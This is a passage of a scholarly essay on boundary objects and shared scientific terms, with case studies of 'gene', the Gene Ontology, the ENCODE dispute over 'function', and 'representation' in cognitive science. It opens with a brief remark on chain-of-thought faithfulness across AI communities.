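By this standard, "faithfulness" is not a boundary object merely because several AI communities use the word. They would also need joint work that depends on the term, and precise versions of it that they can relate to one another. The chain of thought is a stronger candidate because all three communities already use it for their own purposes. But it meets Star's conditions only where the communities need something from each other, as when safety researchers want to know whether efficiency training has removed a warning from the text.

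### Whether anything vague qualifies

Star was also repeatedly asked whether everything is a boundary object. In her 1997 email she agreed with a colleague, Yrjö Engeström, who had complained of "theoretical bloating". The complaint was still current in 2026, when Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, cited an analysis in which Lee objects to the concept's use as a catch-all.

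Star replied with the example of the American flag. People disagree about what it means, but pointing this out explains very little. As Stoytcheva notes in *The American flag in context*, Star was more interested in the people whose work brings them together around the flag, such as those who make and sell it. The concept of a boundary object might help explain how they coordinate.

This reply excludes most trivial uses but does not give a sharp test. Star wanted people to judge the concept by where it helps an analysis and declined to police how others used it, so two careful researchers could still disagree about a borderline case. Geoffrey Bowker, her partner and co-author, writes in his preface to the German collection that the real question for her was when something is a boundary object. The same thing may therefore qualify during one project and stop qualifying when the project ends.

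Landa-Oregi and colleagues describe cooperation in regulatory sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act, where companies can test an AI system while a public authority supervises and advises them. Earlier research had described both the system and the law as boundary objects in this setting. But the law is abstract, and companies, technical experts and regulators may start working together before they know what it requires of a particular system. An accuracy of 99%, for example, might be acceptable for a security camera but not for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians. Landa-Oregi and colleagues therefore built a tool to help these groups connect legal requirements to specific tests. They call such tools boundary negotiating artifacts, Lee's term for things that people use to work out what a shared object is. They have not yet evaluated how well theirs works.

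### Whether the stronger group sets the common version

A more serious objection is that talk of cooperation can hide who is in charge. Star and Griesemer contrast boundary objects with imposition, coercion and silencing, and they expect a protocol to fail if it simply imposes one group's vision on the others. According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, part of an online guide to the concept, Bowker and Star (1999) limited the term to objects shared by relatively equal groups and excluded the weights and measures that colonial governments imposed.

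The guide also cites Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports and reached a harsher conclusion in 2011. He argued that creating or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention", meaning roughly that one group is trying to make its own view the accepted one.

The museum gives both sides some support. Grinnell wrote the forms, and collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to use them. Alexander could hire and fire the staff. But although Grinnell had more influence than the amateurs, he could not simply dictate. He chose research problems that suited the region Alexander wanted to document, and he kept his demands low enough for amateurs to go on enjoying their hobby.

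Huvila's "always" is probably too strong if it means that one side must dominate, since several groups can try to shape the same object and all partly succeed. But if coerced cases do not count by definition, as Bowker and Star reply, then calling something a boundary object assumes that the groups were fairly equal, which a researcher has to establish separately. Star and Griesemer's prediction of failure is also doubtful, because a government can keep an unpopular standard in use as long as it can enforce it. A researcher can learn more by asking who can change the common version and whether the other groups could refuse to use it.

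### How a boundary object differs from a trading zone

A boundary object is something that several groups use, while a trading zone is a setting where they deal with each other, often with the help of a new language. The museum was a trading zone in Galison's sense, because trappers exchanged skins for money, amateurs exchanged specimens for scientific classification, and Alexander's support gave her influence over the museum. The specimens, maps and forms were boundary objects within that zone.

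The two ideas overlap. Star and Griesemer call the museum's methods a "lingua franca" between amateurs and professionals, and say that agreed protocols go beyond trading. But the amateurs could follow those protocols for years without learning any ecology, and Grinnell did not need them to learn it. Working with engineers at MIT, by contrast, changed how Schwinger did physics.

The two ideas therefore require different evidence. Someone looking for a trading language would check whether the groups can now discuss or calculate things together that they could not before. Someone looking for a boundary object would examine how each group adapts the object and whether the groups keep returning to a common version. They may do so indefinitely without their ideas becoming more alike. Groups that also share a theory and a set of methods have what the sociologist Joan Fujimura called a standardized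 package, which ties them together more closely.

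## Genomics: the shared words "gene" and "function"

Biologists have used the word "gene" for more than a century without settling on one definition. To describe what genes do, they have built a vocabulary with written definitions that curators maintain. In cancer research, many laboratories adopted what Fujimura called a standardized package. Shared words have also caused trouble, most publicly in 2012, when a large project announced how much of human DNA has a "function".

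### What biologists mean by "gene"

Early geneticists could not observe genes directly. They crossed plants or flies, counted the offspring with each trait, and inferred inherited factors from the ratios. Griffiths and Stotz write in *Gene* that the gene had a dual identity in the first three decades of genetics. It was a tool for predicting the results of crosses, and it was also presumed to be a physical thing in the cell.

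In a 1994 paper listed on PhilArchive, the philosopher Kenneth Waters bases the classical concept of the gene on the single principle that differences in genes cause differences in traits. Molecular biology added a second concept, in which a gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell uses to make a particular product, usually a protein.

The two concepts can pick out different pieces of DNA. Most adults in northern Europe can digest the sugar in milk, while most people elsewhere lose the ability after childhood. The difference is inherited much like the traits Mendel studied in peas, so a classical geneticist can correctly speak of a gene for digesting milk. In Europeans, adults keep the ability mainly because of a change to a single letter of DNA. By a molecular biologist's definition, that letter lies inside a neighbouring gene, about 14,000 letters away from the gene for the enzyme that digests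 the sugar.

Genomics, the study of an organism's entire DNA, made the boundaries of a gene harder to draw. A cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out some pieces (introns) and joins the rest (exons), often in more than one way. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) listed 20,687 human genes that code for proteins, with an average of 6.3 RNA versions each. The share of the genome these genes occupy depends on what is counted as part of a gene. The parts that code for protein cover 1.22%. Counting everything from the first protein-coding letter to the last, introns included, raises the figure to 33.45%, and adding the control region at the start and the tail at the end raises it to 39.54%.

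In *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes* (2004), Stotz, Griffiths and Knight surveyed biological scientists at the University of Sydney to test whether ideas about genes differ between fields. A draft questionnaire, Stotz's *Representing the role of genes in development* (1999), asked for each person's field, with options from ecology to plant breeding. For several questions, respondents had to mark every answer they agreed with and then choose the best one. This format can reveal differences in emphasis even between people who accept the same statements.

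The survey gave "tentative support" to some hypotheses about differences between fields. This modest result, from one university, does not show how much the differences affect research. Stotz and Griffiths explain in *Genes* that they wanted to map how the gene concept varies and explore why it varies and with what effects, rather than find a correct definition.

Biologists could continue their research without a single definition of "gene" because they mostly exchange things like flies, DNA samples and sequences. In *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, Griffiths and Stotz separate three concepts of the gene. The instrumental gene helps researchers design and interpret experiments that link DNA to traits. The postgenomic gene is part of the unfinished effort to explain how the genome's structure supports what it does. The nominal gene is a sequence that biologists have named, and it lets people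 in different fields refer to the same thing without sharing a theory of it.

For example, a breeder who finds that a trait is inherited with a particular spot on a chromosome can give that location to a molecular biologist, who reads the sequence there and looks for a change. If the change lies outside the gene that makes the relevant protein, as it does for milk, they have learned something about how cells control genes. Neither has to give up their own definition of a gene to do this, but they would have to agree on one before they could say how much of the genome consists of genes.

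### The Gene Ontology

Databases need more agreement than this, because a search for one term can miss records that use another. The Gene Ontology, which biologists created in 1999, is a vocabulary for describing what gene products do in any organism. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports 39,906 terms. Each has an identifying number, a written definition and stated relations to other terms, such as "is a" or "part of". Annotators link gene products to these terms and record the evidence for each link. By July 2025 the database held 1,135,364 links with experimental support, from more than 185,000 publications.

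The Gene Ontology divides what people loosely call a gene's function into three parts. A molecular function is an action that a gene product performs, a cellular component is the place where it acts, and a biological process is the larger programme the action contributes to. When an enzyme adds letters to a growing strand of DNA, that action is its molecular function, and DNA replication is the biological process.

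Definitions change as biologists learn more or as new groups start to use the terms. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from 2001, when the Ontology expanded to cover plants. It already defined "gametogenesis" as the formation of gametes, or reproductive cells, a definition its curators had written with animals in mind. Plant biologists used the same word for the formation of a gametophyte, a stage in a plant's life that produces gametes. The curators made the definition more specific to reproductive cells and added a new term, "gametophyte development". Both groups could then record what they meant, though plant biologists had to use the new term.

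In another case the curators adopted the wider usage. They had restricted "immune response" to higher vertebrates, but researchers who studied insects and plants also spoke of immune systems, so in 2006 the curators finished a revision that brought these responses together. The curators have also changed definitions because of new discoveries. The definition of "cytoskeleton", a cell's internal framework, mentioned only eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus. After biologists found such structures in bacteria, the curators deleted the word "eukaryotic".

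Leonelli, a philosopher of science, and her colleagues conclude that this work depends on the expert judgement of curators, who receive feedback from users and discuss larger changes at meetings. Curators need training in computing and must know the biology, the methods behind it and how much weight each research community gives to a finding. One drawback is that even small changes are slow. Most of Leonelli's co-authors had worked on the Ontology themselves, so they knew the process well but were not neutral about the value of curators. The paper gives examples of successful corrections but no estimate of how many errors remain.

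Changes create work for other researchers too. Suppose a biologist finds 200 genes that are unusually active in a tumour, and 20 of them carry the term "immune response". If 5% of all genes carry the term, the biologist would expect only 10 by chance and might conclude that the immune system is involved. If a later revision widened the term to cover 10% of all genes but added only two from the list, the count would be 22 against an expected 20, and the apparent finding would disappear. The Gene Ontology Consortium warns that updates can affect such analyses and tells researchers to cite the release they used. In the three years to July 2025 it added 768 terms and retired 4,173. Retiring one group of terms, for proteins that bind to the spools that DNA winds around, meant reviewing more than 2,000 links by hand.

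A good definition also doesn't guarantee that people apply it carefully. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* reports that, as of January 2015, automated methods had assigned 57% of the links for human genes without a curator's judgement.

### Cancer genes and a shared set of techniques

Cancer researchers in the 1980s reached a common usage differently. Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), attributes the rapid growth of research on oncogenes, or cancer-causing genes, to a package of theory and technique. The theory was that normal cells contain genes that can help make the cell cancerous if altered. Recombinant DNA techniques let researchers cut out a piece of DNA, copy it in bacteria and use the copy to find matching DNA in other samples.

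Laboratories could use the techniques to look for what the theory described. A group that studied viruses could send a copied gene to a group that studied human tumours, and the second group could check whether the tumours contained an altered version. Fujimura calls this package of theory and techniques a "highly transportable interface" between laboratories and lines of research.

Grinnell's trappers only had to follow instructions, but a laboratory that joined oncogene research took on both a claim about cancer and a procedure for investigating it. The procedure limited how far the meaning of "oncogene" could drift between laboratories, even without a curator. But laboratories that use the same methods can also make the same mistakes. Fujimura's word "bandwagon" is a useful caution, because her account explains why the research spread so quickly but doesn't establish whether the theory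 was true.

### The 80% figure

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, was a project to map every functional part of the human genome. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* (2013) put its cost at $185 million. Because nearly 99% of the genome does not code for proteins, the researchers needed an operationalization of "function", a concrete procedure for measuring it.

They counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or if it "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". A protein binding to the DNA would count, for example. The consortium combined 1,640 sets of data from experiments on 147 types of cell, and found that 80.4% of the genome took part in at least one such event in at least one type of cell. The same paper contains much lower figures for stricter criteria:

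| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the biochemical events that ENCODE measured | 80.4% |
| The same, without RNA and the broadest chemical marks on DNA's packaging | 44.2% |
| DNA that is open to proteins, or a region where a regulatory protein binds | 19.4% |
| A recognised binding sequence, or the "footprint" of a bound protein | 8.5% |
| For comparison: DNA that natural selection protects from change, in earlier studies | 3–8% |

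The consortium thought that its figures were underestimates of the functional total, since it had not tested every type of cell.

The consortium wrote in its paper's summary that it had assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, went further in public. He told National Geographic, in *ENCODE the rough guide to the human genome*, that 80% would probably become 100% and that the metaphor of junk "isn't that useful". *Science* reported a "eulogy for junk DNA".

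The geneticist Susumu Ohno helped popularise the term "junk DNA" in 1972. He pointed out that lungfish and salamanders can have 36 times as much DNA as humans, although nobody thinks they need 36 times as many genes. Much of their DNA is therefore probably unnecessary, and the same could be true of ours.

### Activity and selected effects

*On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) traces the dispute to two meanings of "function". A part's function can be its causal role, which is what it contributes to something researchers want to explain. It can also be a selected effect, which is an effect that explains why the part is there, because it helped earlier organisms survive and reproduce. Haemoglobin carries oxygen and makes blood red, but only carrying oxygen is a selected effect, because red blood did not help our ancestors survive.

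The argument from ENCODE's data to the end of junk DNA can be set out in five steps:

1. About 80% of the genome takes part in a biochemical event that ENCODE measured.
2. DNA that takes part in such an event has a function.
3. Therefore, about 80% of the genome has a function.
4. Junk DNA is DNA that has no function.
5. Therefore, no more than about 20% of the genome is junk.

Step 1 is a measurement, step 2 is ENCODE's definition, and step 3 follows from them. But step 4 is true only if "function" means a selected effect, as Doolittle and Brunet argue. The word therefore changes meaning between steps 3 and 4, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If "activity" replaces "function" in the first three steps, they show only that 80% of the genome is active, and active DNA can still be junk.

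Step 2 is doubtful even for causal roles. A protein might bind to a stretch of DNA without affecting anything else in the cell, in which case the DNA contributes nothing to any larger system. ENCODE's definition of function was therefore looser than even the philosophers' causal-role definition.

The argument could be rescued by adding the premise that natural selection preserves DNA with these kinds of activity, but the consortium's own results are evidence against this as a general rule. Depending on the class of regulatory region, between 17% and 90% of the elements showed no sign of selection across mammals. The consortium did find signs of more recent selection in DNA that only primates have, but concluded that some of these elements were under selection and others were probably neutral.

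### Objections from evolutionary biology

Dan Graur and colleagues made the harshest attack in *On the immortality of television sets* (2013). They started from estimates that selection preserves less than 10% of the genome. If 80% is functional, they reasoned, at least 70% must have functions that no mutation can harm, which they considered absurd. They also accused ENCODE of wrongly reasoning that because cells copy working genes into RNA, everything a cell copies into RNA must be a working gene.

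*The extent of functionality in the human genome* (Mattick and Dinger, 2013) defends ENCODE by questioning the 10% estimate. Biologists detect selection by comparing DNA with sequences they assume are not under selection, often transposable elements, which can copy themselves around the genome. If some of these elements are useful, the benchmark is wrong and the estimate is too low. The objection is fair, but it explains only a small part of the gap. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range of 3–15% across evolutionary studies, including some that used methods designed to catch what older ones missed.

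In *Is junk DNA bunk?*, Doolittle (2013) proposed a thought experiment to test ENCODE's definition of function. Suppose researchers repeated ENCODE on a lungfish, whose genome is far larger than ours. If they found about as many functional elements as in humans, most of the lungfish's DNA would be junk, or at most structural. If the number of elements grew with the genome, there would be three possible explanations. Lungfish might be much more complex than people, they might spread the same functions over much more DNA, or ENCODE's definition might include many sites that make no difference to the animal. The first is hard to believe, and anyone who favours the second has to explain why the Japanese pufferfish needs only an eighth as much DNA as we do, with roughly as many protein-coding genes.

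### The reply from ENCODE researchers

Many of the project's leaders, including Birney, answered in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014). They wrote that there is "no universal definition of what constitutes function" and that specialists rely on different evidence. Geneticists change a piece of DNA and see what happens to the organism, evolutionary biologists look for signs of selection, and molecular biologists measure activity.

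Kellis and colleagues accepted much of the criticism of their method. They wrote that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". Cells contain much random activity, because the machinery needed to prevent every error would burden them. For one common class of RNA, about 70% of the DNA that ENCODE had counted produced less than about one copy per cell. The total amount of DNA counted also depends heavily on how strong a signal must be to count. Resolution matters too, since an experiment may mark several hundred letters of DNA when a protein recognises only 6 to 15 of them.

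They did not accept that evolutionary evidence alone should decide the matter. A stretch of DNA near the human haemoglobin genes helps to switch off the fetal version in adults. It shows almost no sign of selection across mammals, partly because only primates switch these genes off in this way. A search based only on similarity between species would have missed it, even though it matters to medicine. Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014) likewise argue that causal roles are relevant to biomedical research. This is a good case for mapping activity, but one useful stretch of DNA is little evidence about the other 80%.

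In a letter that August, *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle*, Kellis and colleagues agreed that it was useful to separate selected effects from causal roles, and said that ENCODE's catalogue contained both. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) had suggested in *Distinguishing between "function" and "effect" in genome biology* that all parts of the genome have effects but only some have functions. ENCODE kept the word "function" but had narrowed its definition by 2020, when *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* required biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation" to count as functional. The dispute continues, and IISc Connect's *Dark Side of the Genome* (2026) reports that scientists are struggling to say what it means for DNA to "do" something.

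### Why "function" misled people

A loose definition can't be the whole explanation, because the Gene Ontology also defines a molecular function as an activity. But the Ontology has a separate term for the larger process, and anyone who doubts a link can look up the definition and the evidence. Doolittle and Brunet quote Paul Thomas, who works on the Ontology, as writing that activities are "only candidates for evolved biological functions" until someone relates them to survival and reproduction.

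ENCODE's paper also stated its definition, and gave the 3–8% estimate in the same paragraph. But the definition was lost when the result reached the public, and people assumed a different one. "80% of the genome is active" would have made a weaker headline. Doolittle suggested a motive in a 2015 interview with Gitschier, *The Philosophical Approach*, saying that ENCODE would not have got its funding if it had called 80% of the genome junk, but he offered no evidence for this.

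The conclusion also concerned whether junk DNA exists, which depends entirely on the definition of "function" one chooses. By contrast, a medical researcher who wants to know which proteins bind near a disease gene can use ENCODE's maps under either definition, and Kellis and colleagues reasonably consider the maps far more important than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

Replacing the word "function" with the procedure behind it would have exposed the problem. For a link in the Gene Ontology, the replacement loses nothing, because a biologist learns as much from "this experiment showed that the protein copies DNA" as from the shorter label. But knowing that "at least one signal appeared in at least one of 147 types of cell" is not enough to work out how much DNA a person could do without. "Gene" could have caused the same trouble if someone had measured genes from end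 to end, announced that they fill 40% of the genome, and claimed to have refuted everyone who said 1%.

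## Cognitive science: the shared word "representation" in separate disciplines

Unlike the biologists who argued over "function", the researchers who tried to found cognitive science in the late 1970s came from six disciplines. They tried to build the new science largely around the word "representation", starting a journal in 1977 and a society in 1979. Four decades later, cognitive scientists were disputing whether the disciplines had ever merged, and a survey found that researchers who study the brain were unsure when the word "representation" applies.

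### Why six disciplines adopted the word

For much of the early twentieth century, American behaviourists explained what people do in terms of stimuli and responses, and avoided discussing anything in between. In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began writing programs that imitated human problem solving by manipulating symbols. A program has to store its information in some form, which gave psychologists a model for discussing what people have in their heads. They could suggest that a chess player, like a computer, holds a representation of the chessboard.

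A 1978 report to the Sloan Foundation, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner quotes in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019), listed the six disciplines of cognitive science as psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology. Their common aim was to discover the mind's capacities for representing and computing, and the "structural and functional representation" of those capacities in the brain. The word already had two senses in the report, since a mind represents things such as chessboards, while a brain represents the mind's capacities only in the sense that it carries them out.

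The word could still connect all six disciplines, as the study of family relations shows. An anthropologist notes that some languages have different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. A linguist breaks the meaning of "uncle" into simpler ones like "parent" and "brother". A computer scientist stores those links in a program that answers questions about a family tree. A psychologist times people as they answer the same questions, a neuroscientist records their brain activity, and a philosopher asks what makes that activity about uncles rather than about middle-aged men. They could all say they were studying how people represent kinship, and they could use each other's results. For example, if the program needs two steps to find an uncle but only one to find a parent, the psychologist can check whether people also take longer to find uncles.

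Most early cognitive scientists thought of representations as symbols. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed networks of simple units instead. One network learned the past tenses of English verbs without being given a rule such as "add -ed". Gentner describes scathing exchanges in print, after which the field kept the word "representation" but accepted a broader, less specific idea of what it could mean.

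### Thagard's trading zones

The philosopher Paul Thagard calls cognitive science one of the major interdisciplinary successes of the twentieth century. In *Being Interdisciplinary*, he points to its society, journal, textbooks and more than sixty university programmes in North America and Europe. He explains this success with Galison's idea of the trading zone. In his view, people from different fields need to communicate at least partially, and he asks which people, places, ideas and methods made this possible.

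His main example is research on analogy. Gentner had proposed that people understand an analogy by matching relations rather than surface features. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they match electrons circling a nucleus to planets circling the sun, and ignore that the sun is hot. She and two computer scientists, Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus, turned the theory into a program. They had to write each relation in a fixed form, roughly "revolves around (planet, sun)", before the program could match anything. For this small group, a representation was something definite that any of them could inspect and change.

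Thagard starts from the field's success and looks for its causes, so his account cannot show that trading zones produced that success. Programmes and textbooks show only that cognitive science became an institution, and the disciplines inside it might still have had little in common.

### Whether the field became one discipline

Rafael Núñez and colleagues examined this in *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019). They distinguished a multidisciplinary field, where several disciplines work side by side, from an interdisciplinary one, where they combine into a coherent whole. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, summarises their four indicators:

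- **Authors.** Psychologists were heavily overrepresented among the authors of the 1,020 articles that the journal *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000, and anthropologists were almost absent.
- **Citations.** The journals that *Cognitive Science* cited, and that cited it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014 also showed the dominance of psychology.
- **Teachers.** The mix of disciplines in which teaching staff had earned their doctorates varied widely between universities, and none of the staff had a background in anthropology.
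- **Courses.** Universities had no consistent curriculum, and none required a course in anthropology.

Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". They judged the field partly by the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that a successful research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members do not question.

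Other data support them on psychology. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, had already found from the journal's references that it moved back towards cognitive psychology in the 2000s. Gentner estimates that psychologists made up about a quarter of the journal's authors in 1978 and over half in 2008, though she sampled only two issues per decade. She also cites submission figures from Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*. Psychology's share fell slightly, from 78.0% in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, while the share from AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could count under several fields.) The drop in AI and computer science is more worrying given the original plan, because two of the journal's four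 founders came from AI.

### The replies

A second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published 11 commentaries on the study. Several accepted that psychology dominates but denied that the field had failed.

Gentner argues that the founders never wanted a single theory. When she asked two of them, Don Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins said he had not thought about it and had just wanted a journal on the theoretical links between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Both were recalling their views forty years later, and the written record is less clear. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*, the abstract of a symposium in which Núñez took part, cites Collins's own 1977 article as one source for the goal of a well-integrated study of the mind.

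She also thinks a single theory would have been a mistake. If the field had settled on symbols early, it would have missed neural networks and much of the research on how the body shapes thought. She compares cognitive science to a group of people who speak six languages and are trying to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others, and most of the progress will come from pairs. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, also values the deep connections that the field can inspire between pairs of disciplines, but he calls the field fragile because psychology may absorb it.

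Gentner names one real danger that could count against this defence, which is dominance by a single discipline. By that test, the field she describes as "doing fine" has a serious problem. She recommends, among other things, that reviewers stop insisting on new experiments with human subjects in every paper.

Other critics questioned the measurements. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects that the citation analysis sorted journals into a tree, where each journal can sit on only one branch, so a journal that draws equally on linguistics and psychology has no correct place. He adds that in the study's own results, the core cognitive science journals moved further from traditional cognitive psychology between 2000 and 2014. He also thinks the standard of success suits physics better than a young science, since even cognitive psychologists have not agreed on why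 people forget.

Bender, who wants anthropology back in cognitive science, shows how citation counts can miss anthropological work. One *Cognitive Science* article on beliefs about death in Madagascar cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books. She also found that 12% of the contributions to themed collections in *Topics in Cognitive Science* dealt with anthropology or culture, or used anthropological methods. But that journal deliberately recruits work from outside the mainstream, so the figure is better evidence of what editors can achieve than of the state of the field as a whole.

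The best evidence against Núñez and colleagues comes from the society's annual conference. *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community* (Oey, DeStefano and colleagues, 2020) analysed 11,553 papers and abstracts from 2000 to 2019. A growing share of authors belonged to one connected network of co-authors, and their topics fell into less distinct clusters. New collaborators tended to have similar interests, but those who had already published together were more likely to do so again if their interests differed. However, the study classified authors by topic, so a paper by two psychologists, one who studies memory and one who studies language, would look like a collaboration across fields.

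Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, take a middle position. They describe the field's theoretical language as a pidgin and believe it is becoming a creole. They base this on observing their students and junior colleagues. Neither they nor Núñez and colleagues tested whether people from different disciplines use the central terms the same way.

### How researchers apply "representation"

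Two philosophers, Favela and Machery, tested this for "representation" in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They sent 14,338 emails about their survey, mostly to researchers in the United States, and also advertised it online, and 736 people completed it. After excluding some respondents, such as those who could not say what the survey was about, they compared neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They left out self-described cognitive scientists because only 52 had taken part.

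Participants in the survey read about experiments in which people looked at pictures, such as faces and houses, while researchers recorded activity in a part of the brain that responds to faces. The survey then asked them to rate six descriptions of the activity, rather than give definitions, on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions imply that the activity stands for something: it represents the faces, is about them, or identifies them. Two are causal: it responds to the faces or processes them. The last is that it carries information about them.

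Everyone read four scenarios, each about a feature that might matter to whether something is a representation:

| Feature | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|
| The activity came from one neuron or from a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the difference was too small to be significant |
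| A wider brain network used the activity, or participants learned only that it went with faces | No detectable difference |
| The area normally responded to faces but once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

On average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the faces, and most answers lay near the middle rather than in two opposing camps. They were more willing to say that it responded to the faces, processed them or carried information about them. The disciplines differed very little. In the scenario about neurons and brain areas, the choice of description accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers, and the participant's discipline accounted for 0.3%.

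Yet a very large majority in all three disciplines answered yes when the survey asked whether cognition involves representations. Favela and Machery call this view "mainstream representationalism". Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds it odd to call the wide use of a word an "-ism" when it is unclear what its users are committed to. The ratings support him, because someone can say yes to the general question and still be unable to apply the word to a particular case.

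The result on errors is the most revealing because philosophers generally agree that anything that represents must also be able to misrepresent. A map can be wrong about a town, but tree rings can't be wrong about a tree's age, even though they carry information about it. If neuroscientists won't say that brain activity misrepresents anything, their concept of representation may not distinguish representing something from merely carrying information about it.

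Favela and Machery warn that this vagueness could produce disputes that nobody can settle. For instance, when people use certain concepts, brain areas that control movement become active. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concept, while critics call it a side effect. The two sides are unlikely to resolve this with more brain scans until they agree on what would make the activity a representation.

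Favela and Machery discuss two remedies. Scientists could reform the concept by specifying how a representation must depend on what it represents and how the brain must use it. Alternatively, scientists could eliminate the word and describe brain activity in the causal and informational terms that participants already preferred. Favela and Machery do not choose between these, though they expect most scientists to prefer reform.

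### Whether a useful term needs clear boundaries

In a commentary with the same title as the study, Andrew Richmond (2023) objects that a concept can have a legitimate role in science even if it does not distinguish representations from other brain activity.

Research on navigation shows how this could work. Neuroscientists can estimate a rat's position in a maze from the firing of certain cells in its brain. Saying that these cells represent position gives the neuroscientists a plan for a model. They can treat the firing as an estimate, compare it with the rat's true position, and look for other cells that use the estimate to choose a turn. They can build and test this model without deciding whether a thermostat represents temperature.

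Richmond overstates his opponents' conclusion. He takes them to deny that the concept has any legitimate role, but they left open the possibility of reforming it. He is right that hesitation over a short description does not prove confusion in the laboratory, since participants might have wanted more evidence before committing to an answer. However, the scenarios did supply more evidence of the relevant sort, and it barely changed the neuroscientists' answers about representation. His objection also works better for some uses of the word than for others. The model of the rat is judged by its predictions, whatever anyone calls the cells, but the dispute about movement areas is about whether the activity is a representation.

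### The jingle and jangle fallacies

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Edward Thorndike described it in 1904 and credited the term to Herbert Aikins. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are different because their names differ.

The term "working memory" can lead to a jingle fallacy, in which people assume two things are the same because they share a name. In research on people, it usually means keeping information in mind for a few seconds while using it, as in mental arithmetic. In some research on rats, it means remembering what matters only for the current trial, such as which arms of a maze the rat has already visited, sometimes for hours. A drug that improves this ability in rats may therefore not improve mental arithmetic in people.

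"Grit", or perseverance and passion for long-term goals, is a likely case of the jangle fallacy. In *Much Ado About Grit*, Marcus Credé and colleagues (2017) combined the results of earlier studies and found that, after correcting for measurement error, grit had a correlation of 0.84 with conscientiousness, a personality trait that psychologists had measured for decades. A correlation alone does not prove that two things are the same. For example, children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age. But with a correlation this high, anyone who says that grit is new needs to show how it differs from conscientiousness.

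Researchers can make both mistakes with "representation". A psychologist's model may need a stored link between "uncle" and "brother", and a neuroscientist may be able to tell from a brain scan when someone is thinking of an uncle. Concluding that the scan has found the psychologist's link would be a jingle fallacy. Participants in the survey also rated "represents" and "identifies" almost alike, so two researchers who argue over whether a brain area represents or identifies something may not actually disagree.

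### The Cognitive Atlas

Russell Poldrack and colleagues tried to address such problems in *The Cognitive Atlas* (2011), which introduced an online database of terms for mental processes and the tasks psychologists use to study them. Like the Gene Ontology, the database defines its terms and records how they relate to one another. Researchers could contribute to it and discuss the definitions.

The database's most useful feature is that it separates mental processes from the tasks used to study them. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They take longer than when the word and the ink match. Anyone can repeat the task, but psychologists may disagree about whether the delay measures attention, the ability to suppress a habit, or something else. The database has separate entries for the task, the comparison between conditions, and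 the process that the comparison is supposed to measure. Someone who doubts that the comparison measures that process can then challenge the claim without disputing what the participants did.

The Atlas has been used mainly for data sharing. NeuroVault, a public collection of brain maps, uses its terms to label the task performed in the scanner. The Brain Imaging Data Structure, a common standard for organising scans, recommends but does not require that researchers link to the matching task in the Atlas. Both uses help people find comparable data. They involve the tasks, which are the less controversial half of the database because two laboratories can give the Stroop task the same label and still disagree about what it measures.

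### Sharing a word without merging

"Representation" gave people from different disciplines a reason to read each other's work, and small groups could define it precisely when a project required it. Gentner and the computer scientists had to agree on a written form before their program would run, but they did not have to settle the word's meaning for anyone else or merge their departments.

In their survey, Favela and Machery found little difference between disciplines in the meaning of "representation", and little precision in any of them. If each discipline had its own precise meaning, a good dictionary could clear up much of the remaining confusion. In Star's terms, they found only a loose, shared version of the concept at the level of whole disciplines. Tighter versions may well exist in specialties, which the sample was too small to compare.

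Merging the disciplines might not have made the word "representation" any clearer. For most of two decades, the majority of submissions to the journal *Cognitive Science* came from psychology, which is about as close as the field has come to being a single discipline. Yet the psychologists who took the survey were, on average, undecided about whether a brain area that responds to faces represents faces.

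## Faithfulness: what the word means to each community

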